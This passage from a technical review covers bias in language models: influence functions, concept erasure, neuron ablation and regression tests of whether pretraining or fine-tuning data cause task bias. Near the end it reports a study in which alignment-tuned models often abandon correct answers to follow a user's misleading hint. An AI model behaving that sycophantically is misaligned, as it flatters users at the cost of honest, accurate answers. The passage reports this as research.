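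*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares such counts between two corpora. "Professor" was more strongly associated with male pronouns, and "model" with female pronouns, in Wikipedia than in a large collection of web text, although many of the other differences were not significant. The researchers also calculated the average negative sentiment of sentences that name particular groups, a calculation that would be easy to repeat for lawyers.

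### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Counts show what the corpus contains, but not how much each text changed the embeddings. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution to a bias as

differential bias = B(embeddings trained on the whole corpus) − B(embeddings trained without the document)

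where B is a bias measure, in their case the WEAT effect size. Retraining once for every document would take far too long. They used influence functions instead, a statistical method that estimates how a trained model would change if some of its training data were missing.

The method was practical because Brunet and colleagues used GloVe, which learns non-contextual embeddings from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. This table is the sum of the tables for the individual documents, so they could remove a document by subtracting its counts. They also held some of GloVe's other parameters fixed, which let them update each word's vector separately. For a WEAT score, they only had to update the vectors of the test words that appeared in the removed document.

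The researchers tested the method on Simple English Wikipedia and 20 years of *New York Times* articles. Removing one article has a smaller effect than the random variation between training runs, so they removed sets of articles, retrained several times and compared the actual change in bias with the estimate. The two matched closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setup. Removing the sets chosen by the method changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen sets.

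In the newspaper corpus, the association of science with men and arts with women had an effect size of 1.14, and removing 0.07% of the articles reversed it. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten most influential articles reduced the same bias by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a simpler method based on word counts reduced it by only 4%. In word2vec, which learns differently, removing 10,000 selected newspaper articles (less than 1% of the corpus) also lowered the effect size, from 1.35 to 0.11.

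Most of the influential articles were ones you would expect. Obituaries of male scientists increased the bias, and an article about the unequal pay of women astronomers reduced it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science and arts words. Similarly, an article about careless "attorneys" could affect the embedding of "lawyer", but a count of sentences containing "lawyer" would not include it.

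Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. Removing articles changed the embeddings of rare words most, and a few rare words can change the whole WEAT score. The reversal therefore does not mean that 0.07% of the articles contained most of the newspaper's gender bias. A tester who traces the lawyer association should repeat the calculation without the rarest trait words.

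### Tracing a bias in BERT to its training text

BERT has no table of word pairs to subtract from, and its 110 million parameters are shared by all words. The general formula for influence, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give it in *Under the Influence*, is

influence of text z on test sentence q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's prediction error. ∇L lists how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and H (the Hessian) gives how those rates of change vary with the parameters. The influence is large when adjusting the model to predict z better also makes it predict q better. For BERT, H would have 110 million rows and as many columns, so every practical method approximates it. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) replaces L(q) with a WEAT score, so the formula traces a bias instead of a prediction. That work used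 a word2vec-type model, but for BERT, the log-probability score for "lawyer" and "careless" could replace L(q) in the same way.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which rarely happens in large networks. To test whether it works anyway, Sindlinger and colleagues removed from a corpus every sentence with a particular grammatical construction, or every sentence supporting a particular fact. They trained text generators similar to GPT-2 with and without these sentences, to verify that the models had learned the construction or fact from them. Then they checked whether three attribution methods ranked those sentences as influential. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but did not always contain the construction or fact.

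A list of influential texts for "The lawyer was careless" might therefore include many that merely resemble the sentence. One of the study's rankings reduces this problem by subtracting each text's influence on a contrasting sentence, which here could be "The architect was careless".

Newer methods need less computation, but a tester should not rely on only one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a text generator slightly towards an output and another slightly away from it, then compares the two copies' errors on the training texts. Its estimates agreed well with retraining from scratch. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports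 their preferred claim.

Retraining remains the best check, but it takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 hours of GPU time. A small BERT-like model needs much less, and Trhlik and colleagues pretrained theirs in about 30 hours. Open corpora also make it easier to choose what to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues published 10 billion tokens of text labelled with the grammatical role of each word, so a tester could find every sentence in which a lawyer is the subject. The tester could then pretrain two small encoders, one without the influential sentences and one without an equal number of randomly chosen sentences about lawyers. If only the first lacks the association, it probably came from the influential sentences.

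### Following the association through training

Checkpoints, which are copies of an encoder saved during training, show when an association forms. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, pretrained a Dutch BERT on 508 books, about 26 million words. They trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's embeddings to tell male words such as "king" from female words such as "queen". Its accuracy rose from about 50% at the start to 68% after two passes through the books, and levelled off just above 92% after about 20 passes.

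The best dimension gave an accuracy of over 77% by itself, but a classifier trained on all the others still scored above 92%, so no single dimension was responsible. If BERT represents carelessness in a similar way, deleting one dimension will not remove the lawyer association.

Klein and colleagues then tested sentences such as "She is a plumber". They used the classifier's direction to score the occupation's embedding as male or female, and checked whether the score matched the person's gender. It matched in 82.5% of sentences where the person's gender fitted the stereotype and in 43.7% of the others. For women in typically male occupations, it matched in 83% of sentences when the job title had a feminine ending and in 9% when it did not.

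The published percentages allow a more direct comparison. The table shows how often the embedding of a job title without a feminine ending counted as female.

| Occupation | Sentence about a woman | Sentence about a man |
|---|---|---|
| Typically female | 60% | 60% |
| Typically male | 9% | 7% |

The person's gender made almost no difference, which supports the conclusion that explicit cues had very little effect on this model. If explicit cues about character had as little effect on English BERT, "lawyer" might keep its association with carelessness even in a sentence about a very thorough lawyer.

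One reason for caution is that Klein and colleagues trained their model on less than 1% as much text as the original BERT, and a larger model may use context better. The embedding may also have moved in the right direction without crossing the line between male and female. The printed formula for the score leaves out the classifier's constant term, so the line may be in the wrong place. The model was also trained on the same books up to 100 times, so the checkpoints show when it learned about gender but not which books it learned from.

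### Neurons tied to stereotypes

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons in BERT that produce a stereotype. They took 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs and used a text generator to help write ten fill-in-the-blank prompts for each, such as "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic", where the missing words are "young people". They then estimated how much each neuron in BERT's feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, contributed to the probability of the missing words. On average, they found only one to three important neurons per stereotype, out of about 37,000 in the smaller BERT.

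This is consistent with the Dutch result. A feed-forward neuron can change all 768 numbers in an embedding at once, so a few neurons can produce an association spread over many dimensions.

Voria and colleagues then silenced the neurons by setting their output to zero. BERT became less confident about the stereotyped group, but it also became less confident about unrelated prompts. In one version of the smaller BERT, their measure of lost confidence was 2.34 for the stereotypes and 2.03 for the unrelated prompts. In the other version, the figures were 1.93 and 1.30. So silencing the neurons was only partly selective, and hardly selective at all in the first version. Lower confidence also does not necessarily mean less bias, because BERT's confidence may have fallen equally for every group that could fill the blank. Silencing the same number of random neurons would be a useful further control.

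The effects on classifiers are also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. It puts the changes in accuracy at 2% to 3%, but the results table lists an average fall of 0.23 for sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1. That fall came entirely from a model that was not fine-tuned for the task, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy did not change. In the fill-in-the-blank test, the fine-tuned models lost more confidence about the stereotypes than about unrelated prompts. But Voria and colleagues did not measure bias in the models' classifications, so it remains unknown whether silencing such neurons would reduce a gap in ratings.

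### Removing a direction from the embeddings

If an association in the frozen encoder causes the lawyer gap, removing it should reduce the gap. The simplest way is projection. For a direction g of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · g) g

The product h · g measures how far the embedding h lies along g, and subtracting that amount leaves nothing in that direction.

Removing one direction from the embeddings is often not enough, because a classifier can find the same information in other directions. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps many times.

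*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same average embedding. To erase a yes-or-no concept such as "this text is about a lawyer", it is therefore enough to make the two averages equal. For this case the formula reduces to

h′ = h − c × [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

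where c is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, and μ and Σ are the overall average and covariance matrix, as in whitening. The fraction measures how far a text lies towards the lawyer side, allowing for how the embeddings vary. Of all the linear corrections that make the averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least.

A causal test should change the embeddings as little as possible. When the LEACE paper tested erasing parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions without fully erasing them, whereas LEACE removed 17. If the lawyer gap disappeared after INLP removed 360 dimensions, the cause might be general damage to the embeddings. Removing the same number of random directions, as the LEACE paper also did, is a good control.

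### What to remove

Erasing everything that identifies lawyers would not separate BERT's influence from the readers'. The head could no longer tell lawyers from architects, so it could not mark lawyers down, whatever BERT associated with them or the readers thought of them. Removing the whole responsibility direction from every text would not work either, because the model needs that direction to rate anyone's conduct.

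The tester should remove only the occupation's component along the responsibility direction. Let r be a direction of length 1 that runs from the careless words to the conscientious words. Let δ be the average pooled embedding of the test sentences about lawyers minus the average for the same sentences about the comparison occupations. For each text about a lawyer, the tester computes

h′ = h − (δ · r) r

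In the first example with toy numbers, the lawyer text was (2, 5) and the nurse text (4, 4), so δ is (−2, 1) if "nurse" is the only comparison. If r is (1, 0), then δ · r = −2, and the correction moves the lawyer text to (4, 5). With the original weights of (0.10, −0.05), its rating rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The gap shrinks from −0.25 to −0.05, so the responsibility direction accounted for 0.20 of it.

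The second number still distinguishes the lawyer text from the nurse text. If the tester retrains the head on the corrected embeddings and the real ratings, the head can still learn a prejudice that the readers expressed. The two kinds of removal therefore lead to different predictions.

| What the tester removes | If BERT's association causes the gap | If the ratings cause the gap |
|---|---|---|
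| Everything that identifies lawyers | The gap disappears | The gap disappears |
| Only the lawyers' component along the responsibility direction | The gap disappears | The gap remains |

If both contribute, the gap should shrink but not disappear. No published study appears to have run this test for an occupation. The direction r has to come from the trait words, not from the head's weights, because removing the difference along those weights would eliminate the original gap whatever its source. If r misses part of what BERT associates with carelessness, some of BERT's contribution will remain and could be mistaken for the readers'. If the head is trained on many fairly rated texts about lawyers, it can learn to compensate for BERT's association, so there may be no gap to explain.

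The encoder should stay frozen, since fine-tuning could restore the association. As a control, the tester can shift the embeddings of the lawyer texts by the same distance in random directions.

### When a removed bias comes back

An embedding can pass a bias test and still contain the bias. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg found that a well-known method of removing gender bias from older word embeddings had hidden much of it instead. One reason is that "nurse" may remain close to "receptionist" even after the gender direction is removed, and a classifier can use that closeness to recover the gender association.

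The LEACE researchers saw a similar effect in a classifier. They erased gender from frozen BERT embeddings of short biographies, then used the embeddings to predict each person's profession. The gender gap is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier identifies their profession correctly, summarised over all professions.

| Embeddings and head | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
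| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, head not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, head refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining the head undid about two thirds of the improvement, so a tester should measure the lawyer gap both before and after retraining. The first measurement shows whether the existing head used what was removed, and the second shows whether a retrained head can use a substitute.

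He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some recovery is unavoidable when the erased concept is related to the labels. Suppose that 70% of lawyer texts have low ratings, compared with 40% of other texts. Suppose also that erasure worked perfectly within each rating, so that low-rated texts had the same average embedding, m₁, whoever they were about, and high-rated texts had the average m₂. The overall averages would then be

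lawyers: 0.7 m₁ + 0.3 m₂

others: 0.4 m₁ + 0.6 m₂

The overall averages differ by 0.3 (m₁ − m₂). LEACE makes them equal, so m₁ would have to equal m₂, and a linear head could no longer tell low-rated texts from high-rated ones. For the embeddings to stay useful to a linear head, some difference between lawyers and others must remain among texts with the same rating.

He and colleagues confirmed this with four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos. In all four encoders, the attribute erased by LEACE was still detectable among photos with the same label. Their alternative equalizes the averages within each label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear model had lost with LEACE. But using this method for the lawyer question means taking the ratings as they are, including any prejudice in them.

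In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of reducing gender bias in the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. One used encoders pretrained on text with swapped gender words, and another retrained the encoder to separate words like "nurse" from words like "she". The third, Sent-Debias, projected a gender direction out of the finished sentence embedding. To measure how much gender information remained, they trained a classifier on the embeddings of words such as "she" and "man" and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". After Sent-Debias, the classifier still predicted the stereotypical gender from ALBERT's embeddings almost as accurately as before, though with less confidence.

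They then trained classifiers on biographies and on online comments. None of the three methods alone significantly reduced the difference between women and men in correct positive predictions. But Sent-Debias significantly reduced how much the output changed when they swapped the gender words in a text. This second measure is closer to the occupation gap, which also comes from changing a word. Sent-Debias may have done better on it because, like the correction proposed for lawyers, it changes the embedding that the classifier reads.

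The association tests did not reliably predict these outcomes. For BERT, a cosine test indicated that the retrained encoder was much less biased and that Sent-Debias had made the bias worse, while the log-probability score indicated the opposite. A tester who removes a carelessness association should judge success by the occupation gap in the ratings rather than by an association score.

### Hiding the occupation from the model

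A developer who only wants to remove the gap can withhold the occupation from the model. Plisiecki (2024), in *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding*, built an emotion-rating model that receives each word's emotional value, part of speech and grammatical links to other words, but not the word itself. A separate model assigns the emotional values beforehand, and a grammar program identifies the links. The rating model cannot learn that texts about a particular politician get low ratings, because its input does not identify the politician.

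Plisiecki trained the blinded model on the Polish texts from the earlier study of politicians' names. In this model, party and gender explained 8% to 14% of the variation in the politicians' scores, compared with 52% to 67% in the original model and about 24% for random predictors.

With 22 politicians, that result is too imprecise to rule out a remaining bias, and Plisiecki calls it inconclusive. A direct comparison of the models did find a significant reduction in the bias (p = 0.028). The coefficient from that comparison implies that the blinded model kept about 22% of the original pattern, but the standard error is large enough that the true figure could be zero or more than half.

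Accuracy fell considerably. The table shows correlations with human ratings. Arousal is the intensity of the emotion. The word-list method averages the emotional values of the words.

| Rating | Original model | Blinded model | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish texts, positivity | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Polish texts, arousal | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| English texts, positivity | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
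| English texts, arousal | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The blinded model also handles some sentences crudely. It gave "I am happy, and tall" a positivity of 0.69, but "I am happy, and not tall" only 0.43, the same as "I am not happy". Blinding might do more harm to a model that rates responsibility, because whether an action was careless often depends on exactly what the person did.

Blinding might not protect lawyers either. The first model gives "lawyer" an emotional value like any other word, and if the people who rated single words disliked lawyers, that value could lower the final rating. A developer could prevent this by replacing every occupation with "person" before the first step. Like erasing the occupation from the embeddings, this would block both BERT's associations and the readers' prejudice, so it could remove the gap without showing which had caused it.

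## Why studies disagree about pretraining and fine-tuning data

Jentzsch and Turan blamed the pretrained encoders for the gender bias of their film-review classifiers, while Plisiecki and colleagues blamed the annotators for the political bias of a Polish emotion model. Other studies are split in the same way. Most of them bear on what Steed, Panda and colleagues called the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). It holds that social biases learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. In its strong form, it also predicts that the pretrained model matters more than the task data. For example, if BERT associates lawyers with carelessness, a rating model built on it should give lawyers lower ratings even if the readers who supplied its training ratings were fair.

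### Separating the two sources with a regression

A common test fits this equation to many groups at once, such as several dozen occupations:

task bias = b0 + b1 × encoder bias + b2 × dataset bias

For the rating model, task bias would be the model's gap for each occupation, encoder bias would be the occupation's association score in BERT, and dataset bias would be the average rating of the training texts about it. Regressing task bias on the other two is the regression suggested for comparing BERT with the readers, except that the ratings of the training texts replace the readers' gaps. Each coefficient describes one source with the other held constant.

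The coefficients can show which variable better predicts task bias, but not which one causes it, because the average rating may be correlated with something else in the texts. The coefficients also have different units, so the larger one doesn't necessarily belong to the more important source. Both become very uncertain if the two sources agree on nearly every occupation.

Errors in measuring encoder bias cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that both sources matter equally, with true coefficients of 1, that each has a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.7. Suppose also that the encoder score is the true bias plus random error, and captures only 40% of the variation in it. That is about the average for the cosine scores that Schröder and colleagues tested on planted biases. With perfect data on the task texts, the regression would on average give

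b1 = (1 − 0.7²) / (1/0.4 − 0.7²) = 0.25

b2 = 1 + 0.7 × (1/0.4 − 1) / (1/0.4 − 0.7²) = 1.52

The task data would look six times as important as the encoder because the accurately measured variable picks up part of the effect of the inaccurately measured one.

### Biographies and online comments

Steed and colleagues ran this regression on two tasks, using the smaller RoBERTa. In one, the model predicts a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. Task bias is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of "she" biographies that the model classifies correctly and the same share for "he" biographies. Encoder bias is a log-probability score for how strongly RoBERTa associates the occupation with "she" rather than "he". Dataset bias is the share of "she" biographies in the occupation. Here the occupation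 is the label and gender is the group, whereas in the lawyer example the occupation is the group.

In the other task, the model predicts whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic. Annotators labelled just under 130,000 comments. Task bias is the rate of false alarms for comments that mention a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", relative to the overall rate. (The printed formula, probably a misprint, describes toxic comments that the model misses.) Encoder bias is the average negative sentiment of the words RoBERTa predicts in sentences about the group, and dataset bias is the share of comments mentioning the group that are toxic.

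#### Changing the encoder

The researchers altered the encoder before fine-tuning and checked whether the task bias still followed the same pattern. The table shows the correlation between the original task biases and the new ones, across 28 occupations or 50 group terms.

| Change to the encoder | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise added to the embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
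| Gaussian noise added to the embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Sent-Debias at 50 times its normal strength | 0.96 | not tested |

In the biography task, a model with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of gender bias as the pretrained one. Sent-Debias reduced the encoder's bias, but the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

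A correlation measures whether the pattern of bias stayed the same, so it would still be 1 if a change halved the bias in every occupation. In the comment task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall. The comment model without pretraining was also much less accurate (67.4% compared with 94.3%), so its false alarms may have other causes.

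#### The coefficients

The next table gives the coefficients for the unmodified RoBERTa. The second regression for comments also controls for how common each term is.

| Task | b1 without dataset bias | b1 with dataset bias | b2 | Variation explained, without and with dataset bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.043 | −0.068 | 0.485 | 3% and 50% |
| Comments | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.650 | 7% and 30% |

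For biographies, the encoder's coefficient changes from 0.043 to −0.068 when dataset bias, which has a coefficient of 0.485, is added to the regression. These figures imply that an occupation with an encoder score one unit higher had about 23 percentage points more "she" biographies, since 0.043 = −0.068 + 0.485 × 0.23. The small positive coefficient in the first regression therefore came from the link between the encoder's associations and the task data. A small coefficient for a noisy score that is correlated with another variable can easily have the wrong sign, so the negative coefficient doesn't mean that a more biased encoder makes a fairer classifier.

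For comments, the coefficients for negative sentiment and toxic mentions are nearly equal but use different units. Averaging over all the pretrained versions, Steed and colleagues estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in negative sentiment is associated with 3.7% more false alarms, and a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of toxic mentions with 6.3% more. They conclude that dataset bias matters more, but a fair comparison would use one standard deviation of each, and 10 points may be more or less than one standard deviation in the share of toxic mentions.

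The statistical significance of the biography regression is also doubtful. Its 140 rows are 28 occupations repeated for five sentence templates, with the same task bias each time. The standard errors treat the rows as independent, so they are probably too small. In a check that used another encoder score and one row for each of the 50 group terms, the encoder's coefficient was 0.292 and not significant, while the coefficient for dataset bias was 0.624 and clearly significant. The main result for the task data therefore holds up, but the encoder's contribution is uncertain.

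#### Changing the task data

The share of "she" biographies predicts the bias well, but it seems to be a marker for other differences between the texts. Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, which should have removed the bias if the share caused it, but the new pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.94 with the old one.

Removing every comment that mentions one of the groups was more informative, because the researchers did it both with and without pretraining. The table shows correlations with the original pattern of bias.

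| | Comments about the groups kept | Comments about the groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (by definition) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern of bias disappears only when both sources, pretraining and the task data, are removed. Pretraining alone nearly reproduces it, and the task data alone partly reproduce it. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies, since researchers who change only the encoder or only the task data will find that whichever one they changed hardly matters.

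We also can't learn much about readers' bias from these results. In the biography task, the label is the person's occupation, so no reader judged anyone. In the comment task, a high share of toxic mentions may mean that people often use the word as an insult, or that annotators were too quick to call harmless mentions toxic, and the coefficient b2 combines both effects.

#### The same tests on BERT

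Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of these experiments with the smaller BERT. Changing the encoder again made little difference, and the coefficient for dataset bias was again larger on both tasks. Balancing the pronouns again failed. (The abstract states that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect, which is hard to square with this result.)

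They then searched BERT's embeddings for common words close to "he" and "she", and removed the top 75 from the biographies. Task bias fell in every occupation for the pretrained BERT. It fell by a very similar amount when they chose the words using a gender direction from word2vec instead.

So the bias depended on gendered words other than pronouns. But the researchers probably also removed these words from the test biographies. If so, the finished model had little information about gender to use, and the bias would shrink whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning data.

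### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

If the encoder's bias carries over, reducing it beforehand should help. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while penalising it for relying on the names of groups, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the model on another task without the penalty.

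The table shows how unevenly the final hate speech classifiers raised false alarms across groups in template sentences. Lower numbers are better. Gab is the corpus of social network posts that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Training before the final task | Gab, after the other half of Gab | Gab, after Stormfront | Stormfront, after Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
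| None | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier task without the penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier task with the penalty | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but penalty on the final task | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because training on an earlier task reduced the bias even without the penalty. The penalty's effect clearly carried over when both stages used the same dataset. When the datasets differed, the further reduction was small and within the variation between runs. Training on an earlier task increased gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. The difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 8.0 points to 10.5, or to 9.3 with bias reduction.

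Jin and colleagues show that the state of the encoder before fine-tuning can matter. Their result is compatible with the failure of Sent-Debias in the biography task, because Sent-Debias removes a direction from the embeddings that fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies can easily restore, whereas their penalty changed how the network responded to the names of groups. The earlier training also used labels from a task close to the final one, so the improvement does not show what effect bias in ordinary pretraining text would have.

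### Encoder scores that do not predict task bias

A simpler test than the regression is to check whether models with more biased embeddings also have larger performance gaps between groups on a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did this for hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used word2vec and fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. They made the embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or by moving word vectors after training. Then they froze the embeddings, trained a model for each task on top, and compared WEAT scores with the performance gaps.

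No correlation held across all tasks and languages. For English pronouns, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with task bias in word2vec but not in fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with one measure of task bias when the researchers adjusted the embeddings after training, and negatively when they changed the training text. Two encoders with the same WEAT score can therefore behave differently, depending on how they got that score.

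Part of the problem was that the scores measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) compared embedding bias with task bias again, using word lists taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that the correlation also depends on the test data. An earlier study had found a strong correlation when it measured embeddings and task bias on the same dataset, but the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the embeddings were measured on a different one.

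*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 contextual embedding models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It reported 24 correlations between encoder scores and task bias for toxicity and sentiment, which ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. Only 11 were positive.

They then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in CEAT with toxic and non-toxic ones, to match the toxicity tasks. Eight of the nine correlations with those tasks rose and one stayed the same, raising the average from 0.11 to 0.39. The correlation for gender bias in generated text rose the most, from 0.21 to 0.91, but it was based on only about 12 models because the others were unsuitable for generating text. For gender bias in the two toxicity classifiers, the correlations with the new words were still only 0.04 and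 0.17.

Delobelle and colleagues also found that encoder scores did not track unfair task outcomes, and they sensibly recommend testing on the task itself. But the weak correlations don't refute the bias transfer hypothesis. Cao and colleagues compared 19 encoders with one another. If all 19 had learned the same prejudice against lawyers from similar text and passed it on, their scores would differ only by noise, and the correlation across models would be near zero despite complete transfer. Comparing many occupations within one encoder avoids this problem.

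### Evidence from text generators

Studies of newer models often find more persistence. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four text generators on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they measured the difference between how often a model picked it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They did this first using the model's probabilities for the next words, and then using its answers to multiple-choice questions, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of measurements was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed at 0.90 or above when they varied the examples, including how many went against stereotypes.

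Using one measure throughout avoids the mismatch in earlier studies. But the model's weights, the sentences and the measure were the same both times, so a high correlation is not surprising. The size of the bias could still change a lot. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a prompt without examples. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and prompting involves nothing like the thousands of ratings used to train a rating model.

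Most of their models had already been fine-tuned on instructions. In a separate comparison for Mistral and Falcon, bias before that fine-tuning correlated with bias after it at above 0.98. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise cite Ghate and colleagues (2025) as suggesting that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning. General instructions probably contain little about which occupation a pronoun refers to, so training on them has little effect on this bias. Training on reader ratings of texts about lawyers could have a strong effect.

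#### Biases that grow after pretraining

For arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, most of the bias appears after pretraining. Vo and colleagues call a model biased on a request if it gives the same answer in more than 65% of 30 tries. Olmo-3-7B was biased on 17.8% of requests after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. As in supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the growth in the last two stages was in preferences that depended on the wording of the request. "Deep" preferences, which survive rewording, rose only slightly, to 12.6%.

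The share stayed nearly constant, but some of the preferences changed. Among the fine-tuned model's most robust preferences, 62.3% matched the pretrained model's favourite answer. The paper also concludes that deep preferences are harder to remove, because further training on varied answers reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3. But there were fewer deep preferences to begin with, and in relative terms both fell by about 41%. Changing only the prompt did reduce deep preferences less, by 15% compared with 23% for the others.

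Some biases hardly exist before fine-tuning. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the suggested wrong answer.

| Model family | Switches before tuning | Switches after tuning |
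|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are raw counts, so if the untuned models answered fewer questions correctly without a cue, they had fewer chances to switch, which would exaggerate the contrast. The contrast is still too large to explain away easily. Gupta and colleagues also found only a weak trace of the cues' effect in the internal activations of the untuned models, except in Qwen. They note that Qwen's developers used tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. The effects of pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to separate in such a model.

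A model can learn a stereotype about lawyers by predicting missing words. Its tendency to agree with users' suggestions is a very different behavior, which may come from training it to be helpful.

### Conditions that change the answer

| Study | Was the encoder trained on the task? | Did the task data link the group to the label? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues, biographies | Yes | Yes | The pattern of bias survives without pretraining |
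| Steed and colleagues, comments about groups removed | Yes | No direct link | The pattern survives only with pretraining |
| Baksi and colleagues, biographies | Yes | Yes | Removing 75 gendered words reduces the bias |
| Jin and colleagues | Both ways | Yes | Earlier bias reduction partly carries over |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | No | Not varied | WEAT does not reliably predict task bias |
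| Cao and colleagues | Yes, for classification | Not varied | Encoder scores predict task bias poorly |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | No, prompts only | At most through examples | The pattern of bias persists |
| Vo and colleagues | Yes, in stages | Rarely traceable | Mainly preferences that depend on wording grow |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | Most models follow cues only after tuning |

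The main reason studies disagree is probably that their task data differ in how strongly group and label are linked. A model can learn the bias from the task data alone if the link is strong, but pretraining is the main source left if there is no link. The study of politicians' names fits the first case, since deleting the texts about the politicians removed most of the bias. A tester can use the label audit to check whether the task data contain such a link.

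The amount of task data about the group matters too. In Wang and Russakovsky's photo experiments, pretrained bias had more effect when there were fewer fine-tuning photos. But it may take little data to create a bias. Steed and colleagues found that even with only a few mentions of a group, a comment model that started from random weights showed the same biases as the pretrained one.

Freezing the encoder should preserve what it learned in pretraining, and the planted yellow squares had a stronger effect on frozen image models. The evidence from text is mixed. When Jin and colleagues froze the encoder after the bias-reduction stage, the unevenness in false alarms fell from 12.2 to 7.8 on Gab but rose from 6.9 to 8.2 on Stormfront. In a third test, the share of tweets in African American English that the model correctly did not flag fell from 81% to 65%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen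 encoder gives the head less useful information, so the head relies on crude correlations. A tester should therefore train the rating model with the encoder both frozen and unfrozen before assuming that freezing makes BERT the main source of bias.

Results also depend on the kind of bias, because a model can learn some biases directly from task data that contains little about others, as in the cross-tuning study. Finally, an unreliable encoder score will make pretraining look unimportant under any of these conditions. Repeating the regression with a second score, such as log-probability instead of cosine, would show how much the result depends on the measurement.

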